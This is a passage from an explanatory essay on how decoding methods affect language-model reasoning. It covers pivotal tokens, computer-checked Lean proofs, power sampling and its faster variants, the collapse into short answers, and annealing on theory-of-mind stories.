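Measuring the chance of success after every token would take a lot of computation. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, on a Microsoft model, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) describe a shortcut. They compare the chance of success before and after a stretch of text. If the chance changes by more than a set amount, they divide the stretch in two and repeat the test on each part, until they reach single tokens. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, about ten rounds of division can locate a pivotal token. The method can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within one stretch.

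The estimates are also noisy. With eight continuations, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so an apparent fall from 60% to 40% could easily be luck. The standard error falls to 5 points with 100 continuations.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an Eye*, study critical windows, short stretches of a response in which a model commits to one kind of output. They cut a response at successive points, resample from each, and measure how often the original answer returns. If it returns half the time from one point and nearly always from a slightly later one, the model committed to it in between. The method also detects commitment to a wrong answer, and critical windows often coincided with failures on mathematics and reasoning tests.

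High entropy can also signal a decision and takes less compute to detect, but many high-entropy choices affect only the wording. If a trace fails at a pivotal token, the decoder can keep the earlier steps and resample from that point, as some samplers do.

### Long proofs that computers have checked

In 2026, systems that write token by token produced many long and exact arguments, which would have been almost impossible if LeCun's formula described every such system.

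The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis is that the running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 an internal Claude model refuted it by finding an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the model used 14 million output tokens and no human input to find the core algorithm.

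OpenAI's model independently refuted the hypothesis. Both companies have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that two other computer scientists, aiming for simplicity, quickly posted follow-up proofs.

At e = 0.001, the formula would give a chance of about one in 10⁶⁰⁸³ that 14 million tokens in a row are all correct. The test is not quite fair, because the tokens probably include abandoned attempts, though Anthropic gives no breakdown. A formal proof is a better test, since Lean has to accept all of it. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had worked largely by itself for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude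 wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had an independent 0.001 chance of error and no errors could be corrected, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in 7 trillion. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Riemann hypothesis, proved with Claude in November, required more than 175,000 modules of formal proof to pass the checks.

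Checking can explain how this is possible. Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow, so a model can replace it before anything else depends on it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of proving each of 29,500 theorems in one attempt, and can try each one 20 times. If the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of proving all of them. Without a checker, the model might fail to identify which attempts to discard.

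It is less clear how much checking and repetition went into finding the 3-SAT algorithm. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model used Lean during the search. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models wrote the formal proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so it failed on more than nine in ten. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. If each token had a 0.001 chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, even 4,000 attempts of that length would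 almost certainly have produced no results.

The evidence therefore rules out LeCun's formula, at any ordinary error rate, for systems that can check their work and try again. It is less informative about a single trace that nobody checks. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's results. Three of the papers without Lean code had to be retracted because one sign error had survived to the end of their long arguments, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

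Lean confirms that the steps prove the theorem written in the file, which covers local soundness and closure. A reader still has to check that this theorem is the one the model was supposed to prove, which is a question of alignment in Chu and colleagues' sense. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended result and found it correct, although it concerns a slightly slower algorithm that still refutes the hypothesis.

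## Can choosing whole answers by their probability make reasoning more consistent?

Power sampling revises what a model has written without a proof checker, using the model's own probabilities to decide which version to keep. It is meant to sample from the power distribution, which is formed by raising the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescaling once over all texts. On mathematics problems, base models give more correct answers with power sampling than with ordinary or low-temperature sampling. But a low temperature alone provides most of the gain over ordinary sampling, and much of the rest may come from simply searching for probable texts.

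### Writing a block and rewriting it

Computing the sum over all texts is infeasible for a real model, but comparing two texts doesn't require it, because the sum is the same for both and cancels in the ratio of their weights. At α = 2, a text twice as probable as another has four times its weight.

Karan and Du exploit this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, whose first version dates from 1953. It holds one text at a time and repeatedly considers a change to it. Their procedure has five steps:

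1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature, τ = 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. Keep everything before that position and rewrite everything after it, again at the low temperature.
4. Compare the old and new versions, and keep one of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rewrites. Then add another block and start again, up to 3,072 tokens.

They set α to 4, so the temperature is 0.25. The chance of accepting the new version in step 4 is the acceptance ratio, or 1 if the ratio is larger than 1:

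acceptance ratio = (p(new)^α ÷ p(old)^α) × (q(old) ÷ q(new))

Here p is the model's probability for the whole text, and q is the chance that a rewrite from the chosen position produces that version. The first part favours the more probable text, and the second corrects for versions that the rewriting produces too often.

In the earlier example, A-x has a probability of 0.40 and B-x, B-y and B-z have 0.20 each. If α is 2, the current text is B-x, and a rewrite from the first token gives A-x, the first part of the ratio is 0.16/0.04 = 4. At τ = 0.5, a rewrite gives A-x 30.8% of the time and B-x 23.1% of the time, so the second part is 23.1/30.8 = 0.75. The ratio is 4 × 0.75 = 3, so the algorithm always accepts the change. For the opposite change, the ratio is 1/3, so the algorithm accepts it one time in three.

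The low-temperature draft starts with A 30.8% of the time. Ten rewrites raise this to 56.0%, close to the 57.1% of the power distribution.

That works well because half of the rewrites start at the first token. If the same choice came at the start of a 192-token block, one rewrite in 192 would reconsider it, and ten rewrites would raise the share only from 30.8% to 31.5%. Karan and Du acknowledge that such algorithms can need an enormous number of steps on long sequences. They work block by block to give each stage a good starting point.

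Each rewrite regenerates about half of the text so far, so a trace of T tokens requires generating about 10 × T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For the paper's average MATH500 response of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times. The multiple grows with length and would reach 40 for a trace of 3,072 tokens.

### How much power sampling adds to a low temperature

Karan and Du tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, and two Qwen base models with 7 billion parameters, one of them specialised in mathematics. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The last column gives scores for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. All scores are percentages, based on one final response per question.

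| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature (τ = 0.25) | Power sampling (α = 4) | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
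| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

The paper reports power sampling's main gains over ordinary sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 25.2 points on MATH500, but a low temperature alone provides 19.4 of them with almost no extra compute. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts adds the other 5.8. The low temperature accounts for more than 60% of the gain in eight of the table's nine rows. The exception is Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA, where it provides 2.0 of the 9.1 points.

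Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on MATH500 for the two Qwen models and beats it on HumanEval for all three models. The HumanEval result is less impressive because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics, and it made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming.

The GPQA differences are small. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 3.6-point difference between low-temperature and power sampling amounts to seven questions. Zhou and colleagues reran the comparison and averaged eight runs. Power sampling again scored higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH500, at 73.1% against 68.3%, but slightly lower on GPQA, at 32.4% against 33.1%.

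The balance also depends on the model. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues report that a low temperature barely changed the MATH500 score (36.2% to 36.6%), while Karan and Du's algorithm raised it to 42.4%. On GPQA, the same model scored 43.0% at low temperature but 34.5% with power sampling.

All three tests score the final answer or program and not the trace, so they measure consistency only indirectly. (Stories about characters' beliefs allow a more direct test.)

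In one pair of traces that Karan and Du print, the reasoning does differ. The problem asks which integer from 0 to 17 leaves the same remainder as −11,213,141 when divided by 18. With power sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B divides 11,213,141 by 18, finds a remainder of 5 and correctly answers 18 − 5 = 13. The version trained with reinforcement learning instead states that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 18. That rule holds for 9 but not for 18. The digits add up to 14, and the model answers 18 − 14 = 4. Its later steps follow from the false rule, so the trace is easy to believe. But Karan and Du chose the pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often power sampling prevents such errors.

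### Faster samplers

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) selects among traces instead of rewriting them. The model writes 64 candidate traces in parallel at a low temperature. At every token, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's weight by Zₜ, the sum of the probabilities of all possible next tokens after each is raised to the power α. Zₜ is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and small when the probability is spread over many tokens, so the weights undo the boost that a low temperature gives to texts with uncertain continuations. Every 64 tokens, the algorithm checks whether a few candidates hold most of the weight. If so, it copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low weights. At the end, it draws one candidate with probability proportional to its weight. In the A/B example at α = 2, 30.8% of the candidates start with A,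 but each has three times the weight of one that starts with B, so together they hold 57.1% of the weight.

Power-SMC scored 76.1% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It took 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling, whereas Karan and Du's algorithm took 18.2 times as long in the same tests. Power-SMC generates 64 traces, but it can generate them all at once, while Karan and Du's algorithm has to finish each rewrite before starting the next. Without copying and dropping traces, Power-SMC's score fell by 3.6 points.

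Ji and colleagues estimate the lookahead factor directly. They take eight candidates for the next piece of text, have the model continue each one eight times, raise the probabilities of those continuations to a power, and average the results. The method scored 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's algorithm.

Zhou and colleagues keep the rewriting but change where it starts. A random position rarely falls on an early decision such as the choice of proof method, so the rewrite usually changes details, not the approach. Their algorithm measures how much the model's entropy rises from one token to the next, and picks each position with a probability proportional to the fourth power of that rise. An extra factor in the acceptance ratio keeps the target distribution unchanged. In a simplified model of reasoning, they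 prove that the number of rewrites their algorithm needs grows with the number of decisions. With random positions, it can grow with the number of tokens.

To check that rises in entropy mark decisions, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label the starting positions without being told which algorithm had picked them. On MATH500, it classed 19.6% of the positions picked by rises in entropy as real decisions, compared with 5.6% of those picked at random. The method finds decisions 3.5 times as often as random selection, but about four out of five of its rewrites still start somewhere else.

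With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change raised the MATH500 score from 73.1% to 79.0%. The improvement is less consistent elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues compared the new positions with random ones for two models on three benchmarks, and the new positions were significantly better in two of the six comparisons.

### Sampling from a target or searching for probable texts

All of these algorithms would sample exactly from the power distribution if they could run forever. Talwar and colleagues argue that with realistic amounts of computing, the algorithms don't come close to sampling from it and just keep the most probable candidates they find.

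The difficulty comes from the length of the texts, since two versions of a long passage can easily differ in probability by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. With differences that large, a step that should be random becomes almost deterministic. Talwar and colleagues ran the rewriting algorithm for 400 steps and found that it accepted nearly every change to a more probable text and almost no others. As they raised α, the text more often stopped changing entirely.

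Their explanation, that the first part of the acceptance ratio outweighs the second, can't be quite right for Karan and Du's settings. When the rewriting temperature is exactly 1/α, the powered probabilities in the two parts cancel, leaving only the products of the Zₜ for the old and new versions. But these products can also differ enormously over hundreds of tokens, so the outcome may be much the same, with the algorithm keeping whichever version had the more certain next-token predictions.

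Ji and colleagues' estimate has a similar problem. It averages eight probabilities, each raised to a power. The largest is usually so much bigger than the other seven that the average is close to one-eighth of it, so the method in effect picks the candidate with the single most probable continuation.

In Power-SMC, the weights quickly become uneven. Within 64 tokens of a fresh start, the 64 candidates carried only as much information as about eight equally weighted ones. By the end of the trace, they shared six distinct beginnings. On a sample problem, raising α from 1.5 to 4 barely changed the probability of the texts Power-SMC produced, although it would shift the true power distribution towards more probable texts.

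Karan and Du had earlier found that accuracy on MATH500 stayed roughly the same for any α above 2, and concluded that the method is robust to the choice of power. But accuracy would also stay roughly the same if the power had little effect on how the algorithm samples.

If these samplers are searching for probable texts, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried two simpler searches. In best-of-N, the model writes 16 complete responses at a low temperature and the program returns the most probable one. The program can rank them by total log-probability, which gives the same order as sequence probability, or by average log-probability per token. In best-of-N with copying, the program pauses every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable partial responses and copies them to restore the full number.

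They also trained models to match the power distribution directly, which avoids the problem of sampling from it. The training rewards a text for being probable under the original model and penalises the new model for moving too far from the original. With the right balance between reward and penalty, the best possible result is exactly the power distribution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at α = 4.

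| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base: MATH500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct: MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature (τ = 0.25) | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
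| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Model trained to match the target | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, best-of-N with copying does nearly as well as Power-SMC. It gains 6.9 points over low temperature for the base model, against 7.5 for Power-SMC, and 3.9 against 4.9 for Phi-3.5-mini. Both methods drop weak candidates along the way, and the main difference is that best-of-N with copying uses a plain ranking where Power-SMC uses carefully derived weights. The result is therefore good evidence that the weights contribute little. Best-of-N without copying is a more independent comparison, and it recovers about half of the gain for these two models when it ranks by average.

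These results don't hold on GPQA. For all three models, Power-SMC scores within 1.5 points of low-temperature sampling, and best-of-N with copying scores lower than low-temperature sampling.

The trained models show whether the target is worth reaching. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct had the best scores of any method on both tests, with a gain of 5.9 points over low temperature on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points on MATH500, less than Power-SMC did, and nothing on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues conclude that matching the power distribution helps only if the original model is already fairly good at the task. With one training run on each of three models, that is a plausible reading of the results and not yet an established rule. (Their text also says that best-of-N beat the trained models on GPQA, but in their table both trained models with a score are ahead of it.)

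### Collapse into short answers

The training failed on the base model, which began to give very short responses. This follows from the target, because short texts already have an advantage in sequence probability, and raising probabilities to a power increases that advantage.

Suppose a model gives a bare one-line answer 1% of the time and otherwise writes a full solution, in one of 10,000 equally likely wordings. Ordinary sampling almost always gives a full solution. The power distribution with α = 4 gives the bare answer a weight of 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸. Each full solution has a probability of 0.000099, and the weights of all 10,000 add up to only about 10⁻¹². The power distribution therefore produces the bare answer more than 99.9% of the time. A solution of several hundred tokens can have far more than 10,000 wordings, so in a real model even a rarer short answer could be chosen most of the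 time.

Existing samplers avoid the collapse because they don't reach their target distribution. They start from low-temperature drafts of normal length and rarely come across a very short text. On MATH500, Karan and Du's algorithm produced longer responses than ordinary sampling, at 679 tokens against 600. Instruction-tuned models are less at risk because their training has given them a strong tendency to write answers of a suitable length.

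The preference for short texts may also explain why best-of-N did worse on the base model when it ranked answers by total log-probability (62.6%) than by average log-probability per token (67.2%). Averaging removes the direct penalty for each extra token.

Researchers in machine translation met the same problem years earlier. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne searched for a model's most probable translation. Adding a word never makes a translation more probable, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The search was too slow for practical use, but it was guaranteed to find the most probable translation.

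Stahlberg and Byrne found that beam search, the standard method at the time, missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. Yet the most probable translation was often empty. They distinguish search errors, where the decoder fails to find the most probable text, from model errors, where the model gives a worse text a higher probability. The search errors had hidden the model errors because beam search often failed to find the empty translations that the model rated most probable.

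A moderate search gave better translations than a thorough one. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that English-to-German translation quality peaked with a beam of ten partial translations. With wider beams, the decoder found more probable translations, but they were too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes the most probable translation as commonly empty.

The parallel with reasoning is close but not exact. In both cases, a limited search for probable texts improved the output, but getting nearer to the stated target exposed a flaw in the model's probabilities. However, Stahlberg and Byrne looked for the single most probable text, while the power distribution at α = 4 still gives other texts some probability.

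### Comparisons with the same number of tokens

Nobody seems to have replied directly to Talwar and colleagues. The closest work is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who compared their sampler with best-of-N. For best-of-N, they drew independent responses to each question until these had used at least as many tokens as their sampler had, including its rejected rewrites. They then chose the response with the highest average log-probability. The table gives percentages of correct answers. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so they averaged 64 runs for it and eight for the other tests.

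| Model | Test | One ordinary sample | One low-temperature sample | Best-of-N, ordinary | Best-of-N, low temperature | Restarting at decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 48.6 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| | HumanEval | 32.2 | 56.5 | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| | AIME 2026 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 57.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
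| | HumanEval | 47.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| | AIME 2026 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

Restarting at decision points beat best-of-N in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so the sampler does more than pick the most probable of several independent attempts. The sampler's advantage over ordinary best-of-N was statistically significant on MATH500 and HumanEval but not on AIME.

However, the experiment doesn't answer the main criticism, because it doesn't test whether the sampler reaches the power distribution, and a better search for probable texts would produce the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues also left out best-of-N with copying, the version that came closest to Power-SMC. Simple selection was already very effective in some cases. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, choosing among ordinary samples by average log-probability gained 27.1 points over a single ordinary sample, compared with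 30.2 for the full method.

The table also shows that the most probable response is not always the best one. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 77.6% with one low-temperature sample, but 74.4% when the program chose the most probable of several responses.

### When more sharpening helps

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the condition under which a higher power makes a right answer more likely. Let P be the chance that a text from the power distribution gives the right answer to a particular question. As α increases, P changes at the rate

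P × (1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct texts minus that of the incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the power distribution at the current α. Raising α helps when δ is positive and does harm when it is negative. The effect is largest when P is near one half.

The sign of δ can change as α rises. Suppose a model has two correct responses with probability 0.25 each, one wrong response with probability 0.30, and 200 garbled ones with probability 0.001 each. A moderate power makes the garbled responses very unlikely, which raises the chance of a correct response. A higher power shifts most of the probability to the wrong response, because it started as the most probable one.

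| Power α | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.1% |
| 4 | 49.1% |
| 8 | 31.7% |

In the limit, all that matters is whether the most probable response of all is right.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such differences in 20 MATH500 problems, using Karan and Du's algorithm with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five values of the power α from 1 to 16. One problem reached its highest accuracy only at α = 16, while another was already at 100% at α = 2. On average, accuracy was 17 points lower with α fixed at 4 than with the best power for each problem, and 13 points lower with α fixed at 2. Some of that gap is probably luck, because picking the best of five noisy results tends to overstate accuracy. But the large differences on individual problems suggest that the power has some effect on this sampler, even if the sampler falls far short of its target.

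A program can't compute δ without knowing which answers are right. Xiao and colleagues therefore use agreement as a substitute: they draw several responses, and raise α if the more probable ones tend to give the more common answer. Their method scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at α = 4. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one comes from a majority vote over several samples and the lower one from a single response. (Power sampling can also make a vote less accurate, a problem that *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) takes up.)

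## What happens to a story about beliefs when only the decoding rule changes?

Readers can check consistency more closely in a short story about who knows what than in most mathematics tests, because they can compare each step of the model's reasoning with a few stated facts. In *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, Hu and Zhu (2026) gave three small models the same stories under several decoding rules. Simulated annealing, a form of power sampling that starts at a high temperature and gradually cools, was the most accurate rule overall. Power sampling at a fixed temperature often gained accuracy on one kind of story and lost it on another. It also produced both of the inconsistent traces the paper discusses.

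### Keeping track of who saw what

In one of the stories, rain makes a river overflow, and the water opens a closed valve. A man called Carlos then phones a neighbour and asks them to open the valve. Carlos must believe it is still closed, since he would otherwise have no reason to ask.

To answer, a model has to track the valve's state separately from Carlos's belief about it. The two agree until the flood and differ afterwards. Just after the flood, "Carlos knows the valve is open" would read naturally but conflict with the phone call. So a step can be locally plausible and globally inconsistent even in a story of a few sentences.

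In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. In the classic test, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief, one that no longer matches the world. If Sally had watched Anne move the toy, she would have a true belief.

Hu and Zhu took their stories from BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). Gandhi's team designed a template with slots for a character's goal, first belief and actions, and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled it in 200 times, and the team made 25 versions of each story by including or leaving out particular sentences, for a total of 5,000 questions.

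In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In a forward inference, the story states whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to infer what she believes or will do next. In a backward inference, the story doesn't state whether she saw the swap but describes what she does next, and the model has to infer her belief from that action.

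Backward inference is harder because an action may fit both beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that Carlos noticed the open valve. If he would phone the neighbour 90% of the time when he believes it is closed and 5% when he believes it is open, then the probability that he believes it is closed, given that he phones, is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. Other stories give weaker evidence. In one, an octopus opens an oyster, revealing that it has no pearl, and a diver called Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The benchmark's answer is that Mei still expects a pearl. If she would dive 90% of the time when expecting a pearl and 30% otherwise, the same calculation makes that answer only 75% likely.

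People also find these questions hard. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, human participants gave the benchmark's answer to 82% of the backward questions about true beliefs and 72% of those about false beliefs. The researchers attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character had learned. A score of 100% would therefore mean agreeing with the benchmark even where its answer is debatable.

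Accuracy on only one kind of belief question can also be misleading. A model that always answers with the current state of the world gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. Gandhi and colleagues therefore give credit for a false-belief question only if the model also gets the matching true-belief question right.

With greedy decoding and no worked example, GPT-4 correctly answered 86% of the backward true-belief questions and 53% of the false-belief ones. When the researchers added a sentence stating the character's first belief, the true-belief score fell 24 points to 62% and the false-belief score rose 24 points to 77%. The share of stories for which GPT-4 answered both versions correctly stayed at 40%.

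### Annealing

Hu and Zhu used all 200 templates, with one true-belief and one false-belief question from each. They asked only for backward inferences, because the models were already close to perfect on forward ones. The models were Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each model answered all 400 questions under five conditions:

- greedy decoding with a direct answer
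- greedy decoding with a written trace
- power sampling at a temperature of 0.25
- power sampling at a temperature of 0.90
- simulated annealing from 0.90 down to 0.25

Temperature here is 1/α, where α is the power to which the probability of a whole text is raised. A temperature of 0.25 means α = 4, the value Karan and Du used, and 0.90 means α ≈ 1.11, which gives a distribution close to the model's own.

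At a low temperature, the sampler rarely accepts a less probable rewrite, so it can get stuck on a text that is more probable than its near neighbours but less probable than others it has never reached. At a high temperature, it moves around more freely but doesn't settle. Annealing starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so the sampler explores first and settles later. The name comes from metals, which form low-energy crystals when they cool slowly.

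At step k out of K, the temperature is

τₖ = 0.90 × (0.25 ÷ 0.90)^(k/K)

so each step multiplies it by the same factor. The last column of the table gives the chance of accepting a new version half as probable as the current one, if the sampler is equally likely to propose either.

| Share of steps completed | Temperature | Power α | Chance of accepting a text half as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
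| 0% | 0.90 | 1.11 | 46% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 1.53 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 2.11 | 23% |
| 75% | 0.34 | 2.90 | 13% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 4.00 | 6% |

(The paper prints the acceptance ratio upside down, which would favour the less probable text. This is presumably a slip in the notation, since the method otherwise follows Karan and Du's.)

Annealing doesn't sample from a fixed distribution, and Hu and Zhu use it to look for a highly probable text. But their schedule stops at a temperature of 0.25, so with enough steps and slow enough cooling, its results would match those of power sampling at a fixed 0.25. Any real difference between the two must come from how they search in the limited time available. This fits Talwar and colleagues' finding that power sampling acts in practice as a search for probable texts.

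For a trace that reaches the limit of 512 tokens, the search uses 16 blocks with ten rewrites after each, and generates about 40 times as many tokens as a single greedy trace.

### More right answers, and different ones

With greedy direct answers, the three models scored between 57.5% and 86% on true beliefs but only 40% to 46.5% on false beliefs. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points for 200 questions of each kind. A score of 46.5% is therefore compatible with guessing, while 40% suggests that the model tends to choose the wrong belief.

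No model scored above 46.5% on false beliefs, so none can have correctly answered both versions of more than 46.5% of the stories.

Adding a written trace or using power sampling at either fixed temperature tended to raise Phi-3.5-mini's and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on true beliefs and lower it on false ones. Models that answered with the real state of the world more often would show this pattern, whether or not they had become better at working out beliefs. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same methods often improved accuracy on false beliefs without affecting accuracy on true ones. Its false-belief score reached 64.5% (129 of 200 questions) with power sampling at 0.90.

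Hu and Zhu found that annealing had the best combined results across both kinds of belief, with its largest gains on false beliefs. A shift towards one answer can't explain the combined improvement, because it would gain points on one kind of question and lose them on the other. The combined result is therefore better evidence of improved inference than a rise in either score alone.

The experiment is weaker evidence that sampling whole texts is what helps. It had no condition with ordinary sampling or ordinary low-temperature sampling, and on mathematics problems a low temperature alone provides most of power sampling's gain. Hu and Zhu also didn't try the simpler method of generating many traces and keeping the most probable one, so we don't know whether annealing would beat that too.

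The two greedy conditions differ in their prompts, not in their decoding rule. The closest test of decoding alone compares annealing with power sampling at the two fixed temperatures, where the models, the stories and the kind of rewriting stay the same.

Developers had already trained all three models to follow instructions, so the paper's summary is inaccurate when it says the method recovers this ability "directly from the base model". The experiment shows that annealing can help small instruction-tuned models without further training. Hu and Zhu add that failures remain in stories with deeply nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, or complicated chains of causes.

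### The valve that was already open

The paper discusses three kinds of reasoning about the stories, each from a different decoding condition.

On a true-belief question, Llama-3.2-3B with power sampling at 0.25 correctly wrote that the rainfall made the river overflow and opened the valve, but then concluded that the valve must have been open before the rain. These statements contradict each other, because rain can't open a valve that is already open. Hu and Zhu give this as an example of how higher accuracy can come from errors. The correct answer is that the character believes the valve is open, and a model that wrongly infers the valve was open all along will also give that answer.

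The model has lost track of the valve itself, not of what Carlos thinks about it. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) tests tracking events and tracking beliefs separately, using stories about people moving between rooms. The model must say where one person believes another is, and then give the same information as a fact about the story by saying where that person went when certain others were in the room. A model that fails the factual question has a problem with events, however well it understands beliefs.

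Qwen3-1.7B made a different mistake with power sampling at 0.90. In some traces, it assumed that a change in the world automatically changed the character's belief, even though the character had not seen it happen (the "Carlos knows the valve is open" error). Hu and Zhu mention this error as a reason not to read too much into the model's 64.5% score on false beliefs. But the error leads to the wrong answer on a false-belief question, so it can't explain the score by itself. Either these traces belong to the 35.5% of questions the model got wrong, or the model sometimes gave an answer that contradicted its own trace, which would be a failure of closure, the link between the trace and the answer.

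With annealing, a trace about Carlos went through each possible belief in turn. If he believed the valve was open, he would not need to ask a neighbour to open it. He did ask, so he probably believes it is closed. This is the calculation from the phone call, done in words, comparing how well each belief would explain the action. The reasoning agrees with the story and establishes the answer. Hu and Zhu report that annealing often produced this kind of reasoning, while the other methods seldom did.

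The examples contrast fixed temperatures with a changing one. Both inconsistent examples came from power sampling, so they don't show that greedy decoding is inconsistent and sampling is consistent.

The examples also come from different models and different kinds of question, and Hu and Zhu chose them as illustrations. They don't report how many traces of each kind they found, and they didn't have people label traces without knowing which method produced them. The accuracy scores show that annealing chose the right belief more often, but we still don't know how often its traces were consistent.

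No one seems to have repeated the annealing experiment with larger models or other stories. The closest test is in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which applied Karan and Du's power sampling algorithm to Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics, with α fixed at 4. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0% with power sampling, 10.0% with ordinary token-by-token sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and 11.1% with greedy decoding. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding. Power sampling also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. These problems are much harder than a short story with two possible answers, so the results don't contradict Hu and Zhu's, but they are a reason to test the method on other tasks before expecting the same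 gain.

### When the inconsistency is in the probabilities

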